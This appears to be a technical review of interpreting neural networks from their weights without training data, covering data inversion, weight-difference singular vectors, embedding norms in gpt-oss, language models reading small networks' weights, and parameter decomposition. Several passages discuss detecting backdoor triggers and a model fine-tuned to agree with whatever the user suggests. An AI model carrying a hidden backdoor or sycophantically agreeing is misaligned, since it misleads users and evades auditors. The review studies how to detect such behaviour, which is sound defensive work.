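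The researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 medium on 10,000 examples from each of three datasets: AG News (news in four topics), DBPedia (encyclopaedic text in 14 classes) and IMDB (positive and negative film reviews). They then selected 1,000 of 10,000 Wikipedia passages and retrained the model on those. The table gives accuracy on the original task.

| Data used for training | AG News | DBPedia | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|
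| Random passages | 65.62% | 40.15% | 55.21% |
| Passages with the highest scores | 47.97% | 20.48% | 53.19% |
| Passages chosen by SELECT | 80.05% | 59.91% | 63.79% |
| Real fine-tuning data | 88.32% | 88.01% | 80.87% |

They also fine-tuned Llama 3.2 models on web passages from MSMARCO and measured perplexity, where lower is better. For the 3-billion-parameter model, random passages gave 3.3, selected passages 2.3 and the real data 2.0. For the 1-billion-parameter model, SELECT, which compares gradients with the weight change, reached 2.61, only slightly better than the 2.63 from the much simpler method of choosing the passages with the lowest perplexity.

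### Useful substitutes and the real data

Morris and colleagues conclude that their method recovers essential information about the fine-tuning data. The accuracies are weaker evidence for this than they appear, because the fine-tuned model labeled the documents. As in distillation, those labels carry much of what the model learned, whatever the documents are about. This is probably why training on random Wikipedia passages was enough to reach 65.62% accuracy on AG News, where chance is 25%.

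The selected passages were only slightly more similar to the real data than random ones. The researchers represented each text as a vector and measured the distance between collections. For AG News, the distance to the real data was 1.11 for random passages and 1.07 for selected ones. In a separate test, replacing all the selected passages with real examples reduced the distance to 0.685. Passages with the lowest perplexity were slightly closer than SELECT's, at 1.06, but training on them gave only 63.04% accuracy.

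Every candidate comes from the collection, so the method cannot find a kind of document that the collection lacks. Accuracy on AG News was 36.3% when the candidates were Rotten Tomatoes film reviews, 79.2% when they were Wikipedia passages, and 81.8% when they were AG News articles. From these accuracies alone, an analyst could rule out film reviews but would have little reason to prefer AG News, the true source, to Wikipedia.

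Morris and colleagues also mixed real fine-tuning data into the candidates. As its share rose from 10% to about 90%, the selected set became more similar to the real data and gave higher accuracy. They suggest that an attacker could find leaked training data this way. However, a random selection would also contain more real examples as the share rose.

The method assumes that the analyst knows how the developers fine-tuned the model, including the optimiser. A wrong guess about the optimiser seems to have a limited effect. Across nine combinations of optimisers for the original and the retrained model, selected data gave perplexities between 1.97 and 2.73, compared with 3.39 to 3.75 for random data. The base weights matter far more, since without them the analyst has no weight change to match. For pretraining, the equivalent would be the random starting weights, which developers rarely release.

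### Singular vectors of a weight difference

Zhong and Raghunathan also start from the difference between fine-tuned and base weights, but they look for its main directions before considering any text. They examine the matrices through which attention and MLP layers write to the residual stream, the vector that each layer of a transformer reads and adds to. Singular value decomposition splits the difference in one of these matrices into

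$$\Delta W = \sum_k \sigma_k\,u_k v_k^{\top},$$

where the $u_k$ are orthogonal unit vectors, as are the $v_k$, and $\sigma_k$ measures the size of each term. The vectors $u_k$ with the largest $\sigma_k$ are the directions in which fine-tuning most changed the layer's output. Up to this point the method uses only weights.

The researchers do need prompts and activations to interpret a direction. They run the model on conversations, compute the cosine similarity between its activations and $u_k$, and read the prompts with the most extreme values. In OLMo, many directions corresponded to marketing text and to prompts for the image generator Midjourney. Zhong and Raghunathan then found similar material in ShareGPT, a collection of conversations that OLMo's developers had used for fine-tuning.

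The check against ShareGPT makes this unusually good evidence that a weight difference can point to the content of fine-tuning data. But the researchers identified the topics from the conversations they ran through the model. If none had contained a Midjourney prompt, they would have had no direct way to label those directions correctly.

The same procedure can monitor a model for backdoors. It records the normal range of similarities for each direction and flags any input outside that range. In a stream of ordinary conversations, it caught the first use of a backdoor between 56% and 100% of the time, depending on the model, with a false-positive rate of about 1%. Unlike methods that require examples of the trigger, it does not require an analyst to know the trigger beforehand, but it can detect the trigger only once it appears in the stream.

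Singular vectors also need not correspond to separate topics. Suppose fine-tuning on two topics changes a matrix by $e_1x_1^{\top} + e_2x_2^{\top}$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are orthogonal unit vectors, $e_1=(1,0)$ and $e_2=(0.6,0.8)$. The singular values are $\sqrt{1.6}$ (about 1.26) and $\sqrt{0.4}$ (about 0.63), and their left singular vectors are proportional to $e_1+e_2$ and $e_1-e_2$ respectively, so each mixes the two topics equally. Zhong and Raghunathan acknowledge that they assume the decomposition finds the right directions, and that their method handles overlapping features poorly.

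### Token norms and output directions

Without the base weights, an analyst can still examine the matrices that have one row per token. The input embedding matrix stores the vector that represents each token when it enters the model. If the model uses a separate matrix for its outputs, the loss changes an embedding row only when the row's token appears in the training text. Weight decay shrinks every row, so a token that never appears ends training with a vector of length

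$$\lVert E_v(T)\rVert = (1-\eta\lambda)^T\,\lVert E_v(0)\rVert,$$

where $\eta$ is the step size, $\lambda$ the strength of the weight decay and $T$ the number of steps. With $\eta\lambda = 10^{-5}$ and 100,000 steps, the vector shrinks to about 37% of its initial length.

*What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data* applies this idea to gpt-oss. About 936 tokens have unusually short vectors, with lengths centred on 2, which suggests that these tokens never occurred in training. Finke, who wrote the article, believes the measurements came from the 120-billion-parameter model.

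These tokens make up about 0.5% of a vocabulary of 201,088, and they reveal little about the documents because one would expect them to be missing from almost any corpus. They are reserved special tokens, which correspond to no ordinary text, and a few single bytes. One of these bytes, F5 in hexadecimal, cannot occur in valid UTF-8, the standard encoding for text.

Other embeddings led to the discovery of a string in Cyrillic letters that, according to the article, an OpenAI model could not repeat. When asked to, the model replied with the Malayalam word for "people". OpenAI's models since GPT-4o share a tokenizer, so researchers can use the gpt-oss embeddings to choose strings to try on models whose weights are closed. They still have to prompt those models to confirm that a string causes trouble.

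Long vectors are harder to interpret. Some belong to very common tokens and others to tokens typical of reasoning, especially about code. The article suggests that reinforcement learning on code may have come last, while weight decay slightly shrank the other tokens' vectors, but also that training may make larger updates to reasoning tokens. We can't tell from a vector's length alone how much of it is due to how often the token appeared, when it appeared, or how large its updates were. OpenAI's *gpt-oss* documentation already describes a text dataset of trillions of tokens with a focus on science, technology, coding and general knowledge, so inferring that code was prominent in training adds little.

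*Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (Miyashita, 2026) analyses the output matrix $W$, which turns a model's final hidden state $h$ into logits $Wh$. If $h$ points along a right singular vector $v_k$ of $W$, the logits are proportional to the left singular vector $u_k$, which has one entry per token, so the largest entries identify the tokens with the highest logits. Miyashita extracted these groups of tokens from GPT-OSS-120B, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-1.5B without running the models, and argues that the groups reveal what was in the training data and how developers curated it.

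Finding leads this way takes little compute, but a group of tokens does not measure how much related text the model saw. The group's singular value measures how strongly the output matrix responds to a direction, which need not match how often the tokens appeared. Tokens absent from training may also form groups, because the loss lowers their logits at every position and so gives their rows similar updates. The vocabulary comes from the tokenizer, which developers can fit to different text from the model's training data or reuse from an earlier model.

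### GPT-6 Astra's reading of small networks

In November 2026, researchers began asking general-purpose language models to read weights directly. *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (Takehi, Teoh et al., 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can identify what a small network was trained to do. In one test, the model received the 17,253 weights of a game-playing network as text, without tools, and identified the game as Breakout with 99% confidence. It identified all four games tested.

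The prompt made this easier because it labelled the input channels with names such as "agent" and "moving objects", as Goedecke (2026) points out in *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*. Each input also corresponded to a position on the game's grid. A simple heat map of the first layer's weights therefore shows where the player and other objects move. For Breakout, the player's positions form a horizontal line at the bottom.

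Takehi and colleagues removed such clues in a test on character-level language models. The models, each with about 7 million parameters, had learned from Python code, English, or Japanese written in Roman letters (romaji). The researchers gave Astra only the four middle blocks of layers, without the embedding and output matrices that connect them to particular characters. According to the table in Honnibal's *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post* (2026), Astra analysed these weights with Python code and did not run the network.

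It named the right language in all six attempts, two on each model (Kundu, 2026, *Same Fix, Different Weights*). It also listed exactly the copying heads that the researchers had measured. A copying head is an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current character and looks at what followed it, which lets the model continue a repeated sequence.

Maier (2026) notes in *Weight-Space Programming* that some of the study's results rest on only three or four correct answers. Two attempts on the same model may not be independent, so it is safest to count the language result as three successes. A reader who knew the three candidates and guessed separately for each model would have a 1 in 27 chance of getting all three right, so luck is an unlikely explanation but not a negligible one.

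### The replication with Claude Opus 5.5

Kundu repeated the study with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, mostly on newly trained networks. The table compares the tests of reading weights without running the network. In the last row, one model in each pair had been fine-tuned to agree with whatever answer the user suggested.

| Question about the network | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
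| Which language did it learn from? | 6 of 6 | 5 of 15 |
| Which are its copying heads? | Exact for all 3 models | Included the measured head in 15 of 15 |
| Which game did it learn to play? | 4 of 4 | 14 of 20 |
| Which shape does it draw? | 3 of 3 | 9 of 15 |
| Which of two models agrees with the user? | 0 of 4 | 6 of 6 |

Claude answered "English" in all 15 language runs, with 30% to 40% confidence. It was correct only in the five runs on the English model, so those answers are no evidence that it read the language from the weights. If the test had not included the Python and romaji models, the same five answers would have looked like a perfect score.

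Kundu wrote the grading rules for each experiment before its first run. Kundu also checked Claude's code for attempts to run the network and found none in the language test. The game, control-task and shape tests included ten untrained networks, and Claude identified every one as untrained. The language test included no untrained networks. Another control reordered the hidden units, which doesn't change what the network computes. Kundu considers this control close to trivial because Claude mostly reads weights row by row and column by column, and reordering leaves the same values in each input row and output column.

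The two language tests were similar in design, but they used different networks as well as different models to read the weights. Kundu trained new networks on different collections of the same three kinds of text. The new Python network had one head above the threshold for copying, while the original had three. The replication shows that a capable model given much the same task can fail at it completely while still finding the copying heads. Because the networks differed, it does not show that Astra was guessing.

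The user-agreement test gave the opposite result, but the setups may not have been equally hard. Claude had the models' vocabulary and embeddings, which let it measure how strongly each attention head copied answer labels. Takehi and colleagues' post does not make clear whether Astra also had the vocabulary and embeddings. The six runs also covered only three pairs of models.

### Reading structure and guessing data

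Claude found the copying heads entirely from the relationships between the weights, by multiplying each head's weight matrices to work out where the head attends and what it writes. It also named some extra heads with low measured copying scores, but in every run, all the heads it named scored higher than all those it left out.

The middle blocks alone can't identify the language of the training text, because nothing in them identifies a particular character. Suppose someone replaced every character in the Python text with another according to a fixed cipher, and rearranged the starting embedding and output matrices to match. Training would produce exactly the same middle blocks. They can therefore reveal only properties that the cipher doesn't change, such as how many characters are in common use. Inferring from those properties that the text is Python takes outside knowledge of what Python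 looks like.

Claude made a useful estimate of how many characters each model distinguished, about 75 to 100 for the Python model and about 26 to 38 for the other two. It then dismissed the difference, arguing that the Python model's characters did not fit source code, and never considered romaji.

A similar failure occurred with networks trained on simple control tasks. Kundu added unused inputs and outputs to give all the networks the same shape, which happened to match that of a well-known task called LunarLander. Claude answered "LunarLander" in 26 of 28 runs. When the networks were given a different shape, Claude wrongly named another benchmark of that shape in 21 of 28 runs. The weights did contain better evidence, since an input that is always zero never changes the weights attached to it. Claude mentioned unused inputs or padding in the other 7 runs with the different shape, and was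 right in all of them.

In *Weight Oracles*, Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (2026) fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter language model to answer questions about the weights of toy transformers rather than their training data. The questions concerned anomalies, such as whether one direction dominates a matrix. The model detected backdoors, although its training had included none. At a setting that caught 94% of networks with one common type of backdoor, it also flagged 20% of clean networks. It reported suspicious structure but did not identify the trigger or the data that had planted the backdoor.

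*Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (Ahmed, 2026) found the same contrast in image classifiers. Claude Opus 5.5 received about 125,000 weights as text, along with the batch-normalisation statistics, and had no tools. It correctly inferred that some networks had trained for only about three steps. A saved variance normally starts at 1, and each step multiplies it by 0.9 and adds a tenth of the current batch's variance. After three steps it cannot be below $0.9^3 = 0.729$, so many values close to that limit indicate about three steps of training.

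Claude was much less reliable at naming datasets. It recognised networks trained on CIFAR-10, but gave the same answer for all three networks trained on photographs of fast food. When Ahmed scrambled the weights of a CIFAR-10 network, Claude's best guess was still CIFAR-10, with 45% confidence.

Ahmed also reordered the outputs of a CIFAR-10 network, so that the vehicle classes were in new positions. Claude correctly grouped outputs 2, 4, 5 and 7 together, but it named them according to the dataset's usual order, so it took the outputs for cars and lorries to be those for deer and horses. It interpreted nine pairs of classes and got all of them wrong.

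Most of Ahmed's tests were single runs, and following 125,000 weights by hand may be too much for any reader without tools. But Claude's error on a network trained on satellite images, which had 99.57% accuracy, suggests that poor training was not the only problem. Claude identified a feature for dark green and correctly linked it to output 4, but labeled that output "frog" when it stood for trees.

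## What inversion implies for interpreting networks without data

Interpreting a network "without data" can mean working without an external dataset, working without running the network, or defining its mechanisms without reference to any distribution of inputs. Inversion is relevant only to the first, because it generates inputs that could replace the dataset. These inputs are adequate only if they activate the network's parts in the same combinations as real inputs.

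### Three meanings of "without data"

Sampling text from a language model and studying its activations on that text, as FaithfulSAE does, replaces the dataset, but the network still has to process every token. Inverting an image classifier requires running the network even more, at every step of the optimisation, so even realistic images are not evidence that running the network was unnecessary.

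Some methods analyze a network's weights without running the network, for example by calculating the singular vectors of a weight matrix. But a singular vector counts as a mechanism only if it has an identifiable role in producing the network's outputs, and that role may depend on which inputs the network receives. A definition of a mechanism that avoided this dependence would have to identify mechanisms from the weights alone.

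If a network's file determined its training distribution exactly, an analyst could use the file to calculate anything defined in terms of that distribution, such as the average effect of removing a unit. Perfect inversion would therefore make the dataset redundant, even though the definition of a mechanism might still refer to a distribution.

The weights of a real network do not determine its training distribution. Two datasets with the same correlations can give a linear network identical weights, and many different input distributions share the same ideal classifier. Inversion therefore provides a substitute for the training distribution, which an analyst has to compare with the other available substitutes.

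### The case for the model's own distribution

An analyst who lacks the original data and rejects generated inputs has to choose another dataset, and that choice can change the conclusions. Sharkey and colleagues describe a 2021 study of BERT, an early language model, in which people interpreted directions in its activation space by looking at the text that activated each direction most. They found very different meanings for the same directions depending on the dataset, although all the text was real. This could happen if, say, a direction responds to both dates and song titles, and one dataset consists of news and the other of music reviews.

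A language model's own samples avoid some of this arbitrariness, because plain sampling produces each topic with the probability that the model assigns to it. They are also the right inputs for explaining what a model does when it generates text. In a long task, most of the tokens a reasoning model processes may be ones it generated, so an explanation that held only on web pages would not cover much of its computation.

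Generating inputs also involves choices. The opening tokens and the temperature affect what a language model writes about, and the penalties used in inversion affect what an image looks like. The best defence of this approach is that these choices are explicit and easy to vary. An analyst can generate samples under several settings and keep only the conclusions that hold in all of them, whereas finding several suitable external datasets may be impossible.

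### The case against generated inputs

Varying the settings does not remove a bias they all share. Most image priors favour smooth pictures, so a filter that responds to fine grain may appear inactive under every reasonable setting. If grain helps the network recognise fabrics in photographs, the analyst will underestimate the filter's importance. This objection is much weaker for language models, which generate text without an image prior.

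Optimised images also tend to be ones that the network classifies with great confidence, and this distorts measurements of importance. Suppose a classifier gives the correct class probability $p$ and its only competitor $1-p$. Removing a unit changes the difference between their logits by a small amount $\delta$. The KL divergence between the outputs before and after is then approximately

$$\tfrac12\,p(1-p)\,\delta^2 .$$

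The factor $p(1-p)$ is 0.24 at $p=0.6$ and about 0.001 at $p=0.999$, so a unit with the same effect on the logits appears about 240 times less important on the image classified with higher confidence. If the optimisation raises the network's confidence more for some classes than for others, it changes the overall ranking of units. Mechanisms that settle close cases may not operate at all, because the optimisation has removed the conflicting evidence.

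Analysts can partly correct for this by measuring changes in logits instead of probabilities, or by optimising images towards a mixture of two classes. They would still have to guess how often each kind of ambiguity occurs in photographs.

A network's weights may not encode the inputs it receives in deployment. Images may come from a new camera, or a user may write in a style that appears in no training document. The network will still produce an output, partly through weights that no training example shaped. Even a perfect reconstruction of the training distribution would not be enough to predict such inputs.

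The defender can fairly answer that the original dataset contains no unforeseen inputs either. The objection therefore supports collecting inputs from deployment, or finding an explanation that holds on arbitrary inputs, rather than preferring the training data. It still counts against treating the model's own distribution as the only one that matters. A more immediate concern is that, in the activation-similarity check, feature visualisations activated most of an image network's layers quite differently from photographs.

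### Two features with the same statistics

Matching each channel's mean and variance does not determine how often features occur together. Let $a$ and $b$ be binary features, each active on 10% of inputs. Each has mean 0.1 and variance $0.1\times0.9=0.09$, regardless of how often they are active on the same input.

| How the features occur | Inputs with both active | Covariance | Variance of $a+b$ |
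|---|---|---|---|
| Always together | 10% | 0.09 | 0.36 |
| Never together | 0% | −0.01 | 0.16 |
| Independently | 1% | 0 | 0.18 |

Suppose features $a$ and $b$ are each 1 on 10% of inputs and 0 on the rest. A unit that computes $\max(0,\,a+b-1)$ is active only when both features are. This happens on 10% of inputs if the features always occur together, 1% if they are independent, and none if they never occur together. Which case holds can't be determined from each feature's own statistics. An inverted batch that matches those statistics could therefore include many inputs with both features active, even if the training data had none. The analyst would then describe a mechanism that the network never used in training.

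The last column shows how saved statistics from later layers can help. If a batch-normalised channel in the next layer computes $a+b-1$ before its ReLU, its mean is −0.8 in all three cases, but its variance differs between them. DeepInversion matches the variance as well as the mean, so it indirectly gets some information about co-occurrence.

The information is limited, however. A layer with 64 channels has 2,016 covariances between pairs of channels. If the next layer combines these channels linearly at each position into 256 channels, its saved variances give at most 256 equations for those covariances. Deeper layers add more complicated constraints, but all the constraints together are not guaranteed to determine every covariance.

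Self-generated text has an advantage here because training directly rewards a language model for assigning realistic probabilities to combinations of tokens, at least common ones.

### Interference weights

Feature co-occurrence also matters to an analyst who reads only the weights, because a large weight can connect features that never interact on real data. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Anthropic, Transformer Circuits Thread, 2026) demonstrates this in a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters.

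Virtual weights measure the direct effect of one component on another through the residual stream. If a feature writes the vector $d$ to the stream and a later unit reads the stream with the vector $r$, the virtual weight between them is $d\cdot r$. The stream in this model has 256 dimensions, but thousands of tokens and features share it, so their vectors cannot all be orthogonal. With $d=(1,0)$ and $r=(0.6,0.8)$, for example, the virtual weight is 0.6 whether or not the connection is useful. If the two components never matter in the same context, removing the connection would do little to reduce the training loss.

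Interference weights are virtual weights that are irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour. For example, when the model is completing the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", the correct token after "IN" is "E". But the largest virtual weight on the direct path from "IN" to the output raises the logit of "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training set. An analyst who trusted that weight would conclude that the model had learned a spelling rule that does not exist.

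Large weights can also be informative. The largest weights from a feature for Chinese text raised the logits of Chinese punctuation and of bytes that begin Chinese characters, as expected. The weights of another feature were more misleading. This feature was strongly active only on newlines in code, but its largest positive input weights came from positions in the text, and inputs arriving through attention canceled their effect. The useful weights from the current token were mostly negative and kept the feature from responding to other kinds of whitespace. The researchers found this by measuring the inputs on actual text.

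To identify interference, they scored each virtual weight on training data in two ways. Effectiveness estimates how much the weight changes the output probabilities:

$$\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\text{data}}\big[\operatorname{Var}_{p}(a)\big].$$

Here $a$ lists the weight's contributions to the logits, and the variance is over tokens, weighted by the model's probabilities $p$. For two possible outputs, this reduces to the formula for removing a unit from a classifier. Helpfulness is the average increase in loss when the weight is removed, so it is negative for a harmful weight.

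The model has about 331 million virtual weights. Removing the least effective 70% raised its loss by only about 0.01 nats, and removing 85% raised it by 0.07. Pruning by size raised the loss much more. But effectiveness did not cleanly separate interference from useful connections, because the moderately effective weights included both helpful and harmful ones. In a random sample, 47.6% of the virtual weights were helpful on average. Counting only those that were statistically significantly helpful would still leave tens of millions of weights to explain.

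An analyst could calculate effectiveness on self-generated text, since it requires only contexts and the model's own probabilities. Helpfulness is different. Let $p_{-w}$ be the model's probabilities without weight $w$. If the model itself supplies each next token $y$, the expected helpfulness is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p}\big[\log p(y\mid x)-\log p_{-w}(y\mid x)\big] = \mathrm{KL}(p,\,p_{-w}) \ge 0 .$$

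When a model is evaluated on text it generated itself, no weight can be harmful on average. Real text never contains "utions" after "IN", so the weight that predicts it only increases the model's error there. In the model's own text, the pair occurs exactly as often as the model predicts, so the same weight appears correct. Self-generated text can therefore show which weights affect the model's behaviour, but not which of them make it worse at predicting real text.

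Neither kind of text resolves the hardest case, which is a connection that operates only when a backdoor trigger is present. Such a connection would look just like interference in any sample without the trigger, because its weights could be large while its measured effect was zero. Discarding it would simplify the explanation but remove the part an auditor most needs to see.

### WeightLens and the CLIP analysis

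Methods that read weights directly need a way to reject these misleading connections. *Circuit Insights* (Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues, 2025) introduced WeightLens, which describes a transcoder's features by the tokens that activate them. It compares a feature's input vector with every token's embedding and keeps only unusually strong matches. It also finds features in earlier layers with unusually strong connections to this one and adds the tokens already assigned to them. Finally, it runs the model on the candidate tokens and discards any that do not activate the feature.

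WeightLens runs the network in this last step, though it needs no corpus to do so. The transcoder was trained earlier on a large amount of text, so only the description of its features is data-free.

WeightLens works best for features that respond to particular tokens regardless of context. It produced validated descriptions for 58.8% of features in GPT-2 Small, 32.7% in Gemma 2 2B and 25.4% in Llama 3.2 1B. Golimblevskaia and colleagues then evaluated about 250 Gemma features per layer. They had a language model write new text from each description and measured whether this text activated the feature more than randomly chosen text did. WeightLens descriptions generally did as well as or better than those based on a feature's most activating examples.

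The descriptions based on examples scored higher on purity, which measures whether a feature is active mainly on inputs that fit its description. Golimblevskaia and colleagues suggest that many features depend on context in ways that WeightLens does not detect. When WeightLens failed to describe a feature, the description based on examples was usually poor too, so these features may be difficult for any current method.

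CircuitLens, the companion to WeightLens for context-dependent features, uses a corpus. Its descriptions were best with 2.3 billion tokens, but those from 24 million were competitive. Adding tokens that WeightLens found made the results less sensitive to the choice of corpus, so reading weights can reduce the need for data even when some is still required.

Gentile and colleagues analyze a different part of a network, the matrix that determines what an attention head in CLIP outputs when it attends to part of an image. They split this matrix into singular vectors and express each one as a combination of a few concepts from ConceptNet, a public database of general knowledge. One vector combined "late december", "winterwear" and "barren trees in winter". Naming the vectors this way requires running CLIP's text encoder on the concept names.

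Gentile and colleagues checked the names by searching a collection of about 12 million photographs for those that best matched each vector. A vision-language model generally rated the photographs as fitting the descriptions. They also tested the analysis causally on Waterbirds, a set of pictures in which birds appear on backgrounds that do not match their habitats. They used a language model to select the singular vectors whose concepts concerned backgrounds, then set the corresponding singular values to zero. The table compares the result with removing the same number of values at random and with TextSpan, which uses activations from a large image dataset to choose whole heads to remove.

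| Version of CLIP | Overall accuracy | Accuracy on the worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 73.5% | 47.9% |
| Random values removed | 72.0% | 45.1% |
| Heads chosen by TextSpan removed | 81.8% | 68.0% |
| Background vectors removed | 82.7% | 70.6% |

This is good evidence that the descriptions identified something the network uses on real pictures. The researchers did not need the pictures to choose the vectors, but they had to know that backgrounds were misleading in this task. A similar edit to suppress unsafe content had much less effect. When the queries were unsafe captions, the rate of retrieving the matching safe image rose only from 29.3% to 29.5%.

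A singular value measures how strongly a head can write in some direction, but Gentile and colleagues note that how much the head actually writes also depends on the input and on where it attends. Their method, like WeightLens, therefore provides hypotheses about what a component can do, and both papers use inputs to determine how it actually behaves. Both methods also need a vocabulary at one end of the network. Language models that read the weights of other networks had the same need, since they found structure more reliably than they identified what it was about.

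### Parameter decomposition and generated inputs

Some methods define a network's mechanisms partly by its training distribution. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) splits a network's parameters into components that must add up to the original parameters. Each component should be as simple as possible, and as few as possible should be needed to reproduce the network's behaviour on its training distribution. Checking that the components add up requires no data, but many decompositions meet that condition.

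A layer that simply copies two numbers shows why the data matters. Its weight matrix is the identity, which can be split in at least two ways:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix} = \tfrac12\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}+\tfrac12\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Suppose the inputs are $(\pm\sqrt2,0)$ and $(0,\pm\sqrt2)$, all equally common. The first split needs only one component for each input, while the second needs both. If the inputs are instead $(\pm1,\pm1)$, the reverse is true. So the better decomposition depends on the inputs, even though the weights are identical.

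In both datasets, each coordinate has mean 0 and variance 1, and the covariance is 0, so generated inputs that matched these statistics could still lead to the wrong decomposition. Singular value decomposition does not identify the right directions either, because both singular values are 1 and any pair of perpendicular directions is equally valid.

The later method of Bushnaq and colleagues also judges components by their effects on particular inputs. A small network estimates which components are necessary for each token, and the method removes the unnecessary ones in many combinations, some chosen to damage the output as much as possible. Without such tests, a decomposition could use a separate component for every training example. It would reproduce all the outputs like a lookup table but would not explain how the model computes them.

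Even the most weight-based analysis by Bushnaq and colleagues relied on some data. They used products of the weights to measure how strongly pairs of attention components interact, but they took the usual sign of each component's activation from real text, which they describe as cheating slightly.

In principle, self-generated text could replace the corpus, because the method compares the altered model with the original and needs no correct answers. The main danger is that the generated text might never activate some mechanism. Bushnaq and colleagues expect that decomposing a model on a subset of its data would recover only the components relevant to that subset, so the decomposition should not recover the inactive mechanism as a distinct component. Its weights would still be included, because the components must add up to the original matrices, but nothing would separate them from other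 unused weights.

The paper's main text reports no test with generated inputs. Its model would suit one because it is small and its training corpus, a subset of the Pile, is available for comparison. The published decomposition used about 10,000 of 38,912 possible components, with an average of 205 needed per token. Researchers could repeat the decomposition on text generated by the model, then run both versions on held-out documents from the Pile. The generated text would have failed as a substitute if the version based on it needed many more components per token or reproduced the model's predictions less accurately. A second decomposition on the Pile with a different random seed would show how much difference to expect by chance.
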